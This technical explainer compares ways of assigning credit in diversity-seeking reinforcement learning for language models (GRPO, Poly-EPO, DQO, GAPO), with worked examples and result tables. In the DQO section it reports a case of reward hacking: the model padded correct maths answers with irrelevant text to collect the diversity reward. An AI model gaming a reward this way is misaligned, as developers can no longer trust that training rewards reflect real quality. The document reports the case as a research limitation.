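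### Three ways to assign credit

A designer who wants the update to pursue the combined reward itself has to change the credit each response gets. One way is to score whole sets and give every member its set's score. Another is leave-one-out credit, as in ROSA, which credits a response with how much the group's score would drop without it. The table shows both methods applied to the average product in the six-response group. For the shared score, a response's credit is the average score of the sets of four that contain it, minus the average score of all 15 possible sets of four.

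| Responses | Own product, mean-centred (GRPO) | Shared score, sets of four | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, method A (three) | +0.133 | −0.017 | −0.033 |
| Correct, method B (one) | +0.533 | +0.083 | +0.167 |
| Wrong, all different (two) | −0.467 | −0.017 | −0.033 |

Shared and leave-one-out credit agree here up to a factor of two, and both give a method-A response no more credit than a mistake. Method A already makes up half the group, so the loss in variety from another copy cancels the gain in correct answers. GRPO gives the method-A response clearly more credit than the mistake because it omits the cross term. This omission is a mathematical error, but it protects accuracy here.

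### Set-level products

Hamid and colleagues require every member of a set to receive the same signal from their set-level product. In their grid-world experiments, the agent tried eight continuations from selected points. The algorithm grouped these into sets of four and credited each action with its set's score minus the average score across the sets.

When each set has two samples and there is one correct answer, this score is p(1 − p), so training that follows its exact gradient stops at p = 1/2.

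Part of the method's lead over plain training comes from plain training having no exploration reward. Against the best of the baselines, some of which added a bonus for rarely tried actions, the method's success rate was 6.4 to 7.2 points higher on three of the five tasks and slightly lower on the other two. When the researchers moved the agent's starting position to a different room, the method beat every baseline on all five tasks, by 4.4 to 19.3 points, which suggests that the agent had learned several routes instead of one.

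Orney and colleagues made shared credit practical for language models. Sampling many separate sets for each prompt would be expensive, so their method, Poly-EPO, reuses one group:

1. The model writes N responses to a prompt.
2. A language-model judge sorts them by reasoning strategy in a single pass.
3. The algorithm forms every possible set of n responses, with n smaller than N, and scores each one with the set-level product.
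4. It subtracts the average score of all the sets from each set's score.
5. Each response's advantage is the average of these differences over the sets that contain it.

The expected update is provably the exact gradient of the set score, up to a constant factor. The average in step 4 also depends on every response, but the set scores already give the exact gradient, so subtracting their average only rescales it.

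Following the exact gradient can reinforce a mistake when the model is nearly always right. Suppose five of six responses give the same correct answer by the same method and one is wrong in a new way. With sets of four, the exact gradient gives the mistake an advantage of +0.042 and each correct response −0.008. GRPO with the ordinary product instead gives the mistake −0.167 and each correct response +0.033.

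Orney and colleagues regard this as a strength. They object that with an added bonus of λ = 0.5, a wrong response can no longer gain once the model is right more than half the time, so exploration fades as accuracy improves. The objection is fair for hard problems with undiscovered methods, but a developer would want exploration to fade on a problem with one sensible method.

The harm also depends on the set size. If every mistake counts as a new strategy and only one answer is correct, the best policy under the score for sets of n responses is right n/(2(n − 1)) of the time, which is 100% for sets of two, 67% for sets of four and 57% for sets of eight. Sets of two are safe because the diversity measure gives two identical responses a score of 1/2 instead of 0. The effect should be milder in practice, because real mistakes often use the same strategy as a correct solution and so add no diversity.

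The training records support the claim about exploration. Under GRPO, the number of strategies among correct responses began to fall after about 200 steps. It stayed roughly flat with an added diversity bonus and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. Poly-EPO's final answers were also more varied, yet a majority vote over many samples was at least as accurate as with the other methods. If the extra variety had been mostly noise, the vote should have been less accurate.

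However, the baseline adds its diversity bonus and credits each response separately, while Poly-EPO multiplies quality by diversity and shares credit across responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared credit. A run that multiplied quality and diversity for each response, with the same judge, would show how much the shared credit contributes.

### Does shared credit differ from leave-one-out credit?

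Both teams exclude leave-one-out credit from their definition of set reinforcement learning because, they argue, the members of a set should share one signal. But subtracting the score of the remaining responses meets the condition that GX-Chen and colleagues give for leaving the average update unchanged. For the same score, the two kinds of credit therefore move the model in the same direction on average and differ only in how noisy they are. Even Poly-EPO ends up with a separate number for each response.

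Whether sharing a set's score among its responses rewards mistakes depends on how the set is scored. In an example from the Poly-EPO paper, a set scores 1 if at least one of its n responses is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, the expected advantage of a wrong response is −p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is never positive. Sharing the set-level product, however, can reward mistakes.

### DQO measures the volume a group spans

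*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out credit with a different measure of diversity. Its method, DQO (Diversity Quality Optimization), builds a matrix L of the similarities between the embeddings of every pair of responses. The diversity of the group is the determinant of L, which equals the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. For two responses with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s².

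The determinant is meant to correct a weakness of average distance. Suppose the responses fall into two groups of near-copies, with a distance of 1 between the groups. Their average distance is about 0.5 or a little more, which is higher than the 0.4 average of a set of different responses that are all 0.4 apart. The determinant for the two groups is almost zero. In a test where the model had to recommend a city, training with average distance produced mostly two cities, while training with the determinant produced the widest range of cities. The problem arises with graded distances but not with an equivalence judge, where an even spread over more answers always has a higher average distance.

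DQO adds the logarithm of the determinant, weighted by α, to the sum of the quality rewards. The logarithm falls without limit when two responses are near-copies, so the method first adds the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). If every response received the whole group's diversity score, the update would also be very noisy. The method therefore credits response i with

rᵢ + α log[det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I)]

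where L₋ᵢ is the table without response i. This leaves the expected update unchanged. In the six-response group, with similarities of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the diversity credit at α = 1 is 0.29 for each method-A response and 0.69 for the method-B response. Each wrong response also gets 0.69. Leave-one-out credit measures what a response adds to the group's variety, but DQO is still an additive scheme and has no gate to stop a mistake from collecting that credit.

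In maths, where a checker provided the quality reward, the model learned another way to earn the diversity reward. It gave the correct answer and then added irrelevant text, which moved the response's embedding away from the others. The researchers switched to a reward model for maths as well, and they list this weakness among the method's limitations.

With the reward model, DQO did well but was not always the best. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, its pass@1 was 76.3%, against 76.8% for GRPO, and its pass@10 was 91.2%, against 87.9%. GRPO with an entropy term did slightly better than DQO on both, at 77.0% and 92.6%. But on Dolly, a set of general instructions, DQO raised the average reward-model score from 5.65 to 5.92, while the entropy version lowered it to 4.71.

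### GAPO rewards valid answers for being under-represented

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, keep GRPO's per-response credit and change only the reward. Their method, GAPO (Group-Aware Policy Optimization), trains a model to pick one item from a list. With L items on the list, a response earns

- 1 − (f − 1/L) if it names an item on the list, where f is that item's share of the valid responses in the group
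- −1 if it names anything else.

Suppose the list has four items and there are 32 valid responses, of which 16 name the first item, eight name the second, and four name each of the other two. The rewards for naming each item are then 0.75, 1, 1.125 and 1.125, respectively. This scheme is a form of gating because even a response that names the most over-used item earns more than an invalid one.

Because the reward depends on the other samples, the exact gradient has a cross term that GRPO leaves out. The paper argues that such a reward keeps the gradient estimate unbiased because the formula doesn't contain the model's parameters, but that condition doesn't remove the cross term. Leaving it out does little harm here, because the own-reward term and the exact gradient both lead to an even spread over the list.

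The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 32 responses per prompt and no KL penalty, and tested them on ten eight-item lists from categories absent from the training data. The divergence in the table measures distance from an even spread. It is 0 if a model picks every item equally often and 0.50 if it always picks the same one. With 100 draws per list, a model that gives every item the same probability would still score about 0.01 by chance. The last column counts the different answers to open requests such as naming a city, averaged over ten categories.

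| Model | Divergence from even spread | Different answers in 500 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.31 | 29 |
| 7B, GAPO | 0.09 | 112 |
| 32B, before training | 0.43 | 24 |
| 32B, GAPO | 0.06 | 147 |

The gain on open requests is the more interesting result because the model was trained only on lists. The baseline, ordinary imitation of every item on each list, did not produce this gain. It lowered the 7B model's divergence to 0.19, but the model then gave only three different answers in 500 samples.

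GAPO's effect also carried over to creative writing. Across eight tasks, the average embedding distance between the 32B model's outputs rose from 0.20 to 0.41. The distance rose only slightly for poems, from 0.17 to 0.20, but much more for ideas for a new fruit, from 0.01 to 0.44.

Anschel and colleagues say that accuracy on standard tests stayed comparable, and most changes were small. But on 200 GSM8K problems, the score fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer matching and rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under flexible matching. The model probably became less consistent in how it presented its answers rather than worse at maths.

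The main restriction is that the reward requires a list of equally good answers. Anschel and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would be harder to extend to tasks where accuracy and variety compete.

### How many responses per prompt?

GAPO used 32 responses per prompt, while many maths experiments use eight. The number of responses affects how well diversity can be measured. The table shows the effect of using an equivalence judge.

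| Responses per prompt | Chance that a 10% answer looks unique | Typical error in D for a 50% answer | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 0.29 | 6 |
| 8 | 48% | 0.19 | 28 |
| 32 | 4% | 0.09 | 496 |

The second column gives the chance that an answer the model uses 10% of the time matches nothing else in its group. With eight responses, this happens almost half the time, and the answer then gets the same D as one the model almost never gives. A small group is therefore enough to detect that one method dominates, but not to distinguish a fairly common alternative from a rare one. The errors average out over many updates if the algorithm doesn't magnify them by dividing by the spread. GAPO keeps that division, so even a perfectly balanced model would receive full-sized updates from chance differences in the counts.

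Mean-centring also weakens the diversity reward in small groups. In a group of two, both responses always have the same D, so subtracting the group's average removes an additive diversity bonus completely. In a group of four, the bonus has two thirds of the effect, relative to quality, that it would have in a very large group. In a group of eight, it has 86%.

DQO's experiments on Dolly show a related pattern. The table gives results at α = 1. Distinct-4 is the share of four-word sequences that are unique across ten responses.

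| Responses per prompt | Distinct-4 | Average score | Best score of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-only training | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 5.71 | 8.13 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.73 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 5.71 | 8.83 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 5.64 | 8.64 |

Pairs brought no extra variety, and larger groups brought steadily more, while the average score peaked at groups of four. But larger groups also gave diversity more weight. The gap in diversity credit between a completely new response and one in a group of identical copies is 0.29α for pairs and about twice that, 0.58α, for groups of eight. A developer who changes the group size should retune the weight before concluding that more samples helped.

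Larger groups also take more computation. Embeddings need one calculation per response, but a pairwise judge has to make about 18 times as many comparisons for 32 responses as for eight. Poly-EPO avoids pairwise comparisons by sorting the whole group in one pass. Its number of sets of four still grows from 70 with eight responses to 35,960 with 32, but it can score a random sample of them. If the amount of generated text is fixed, using more responses per prompt also leaves fewer prompts to train on.
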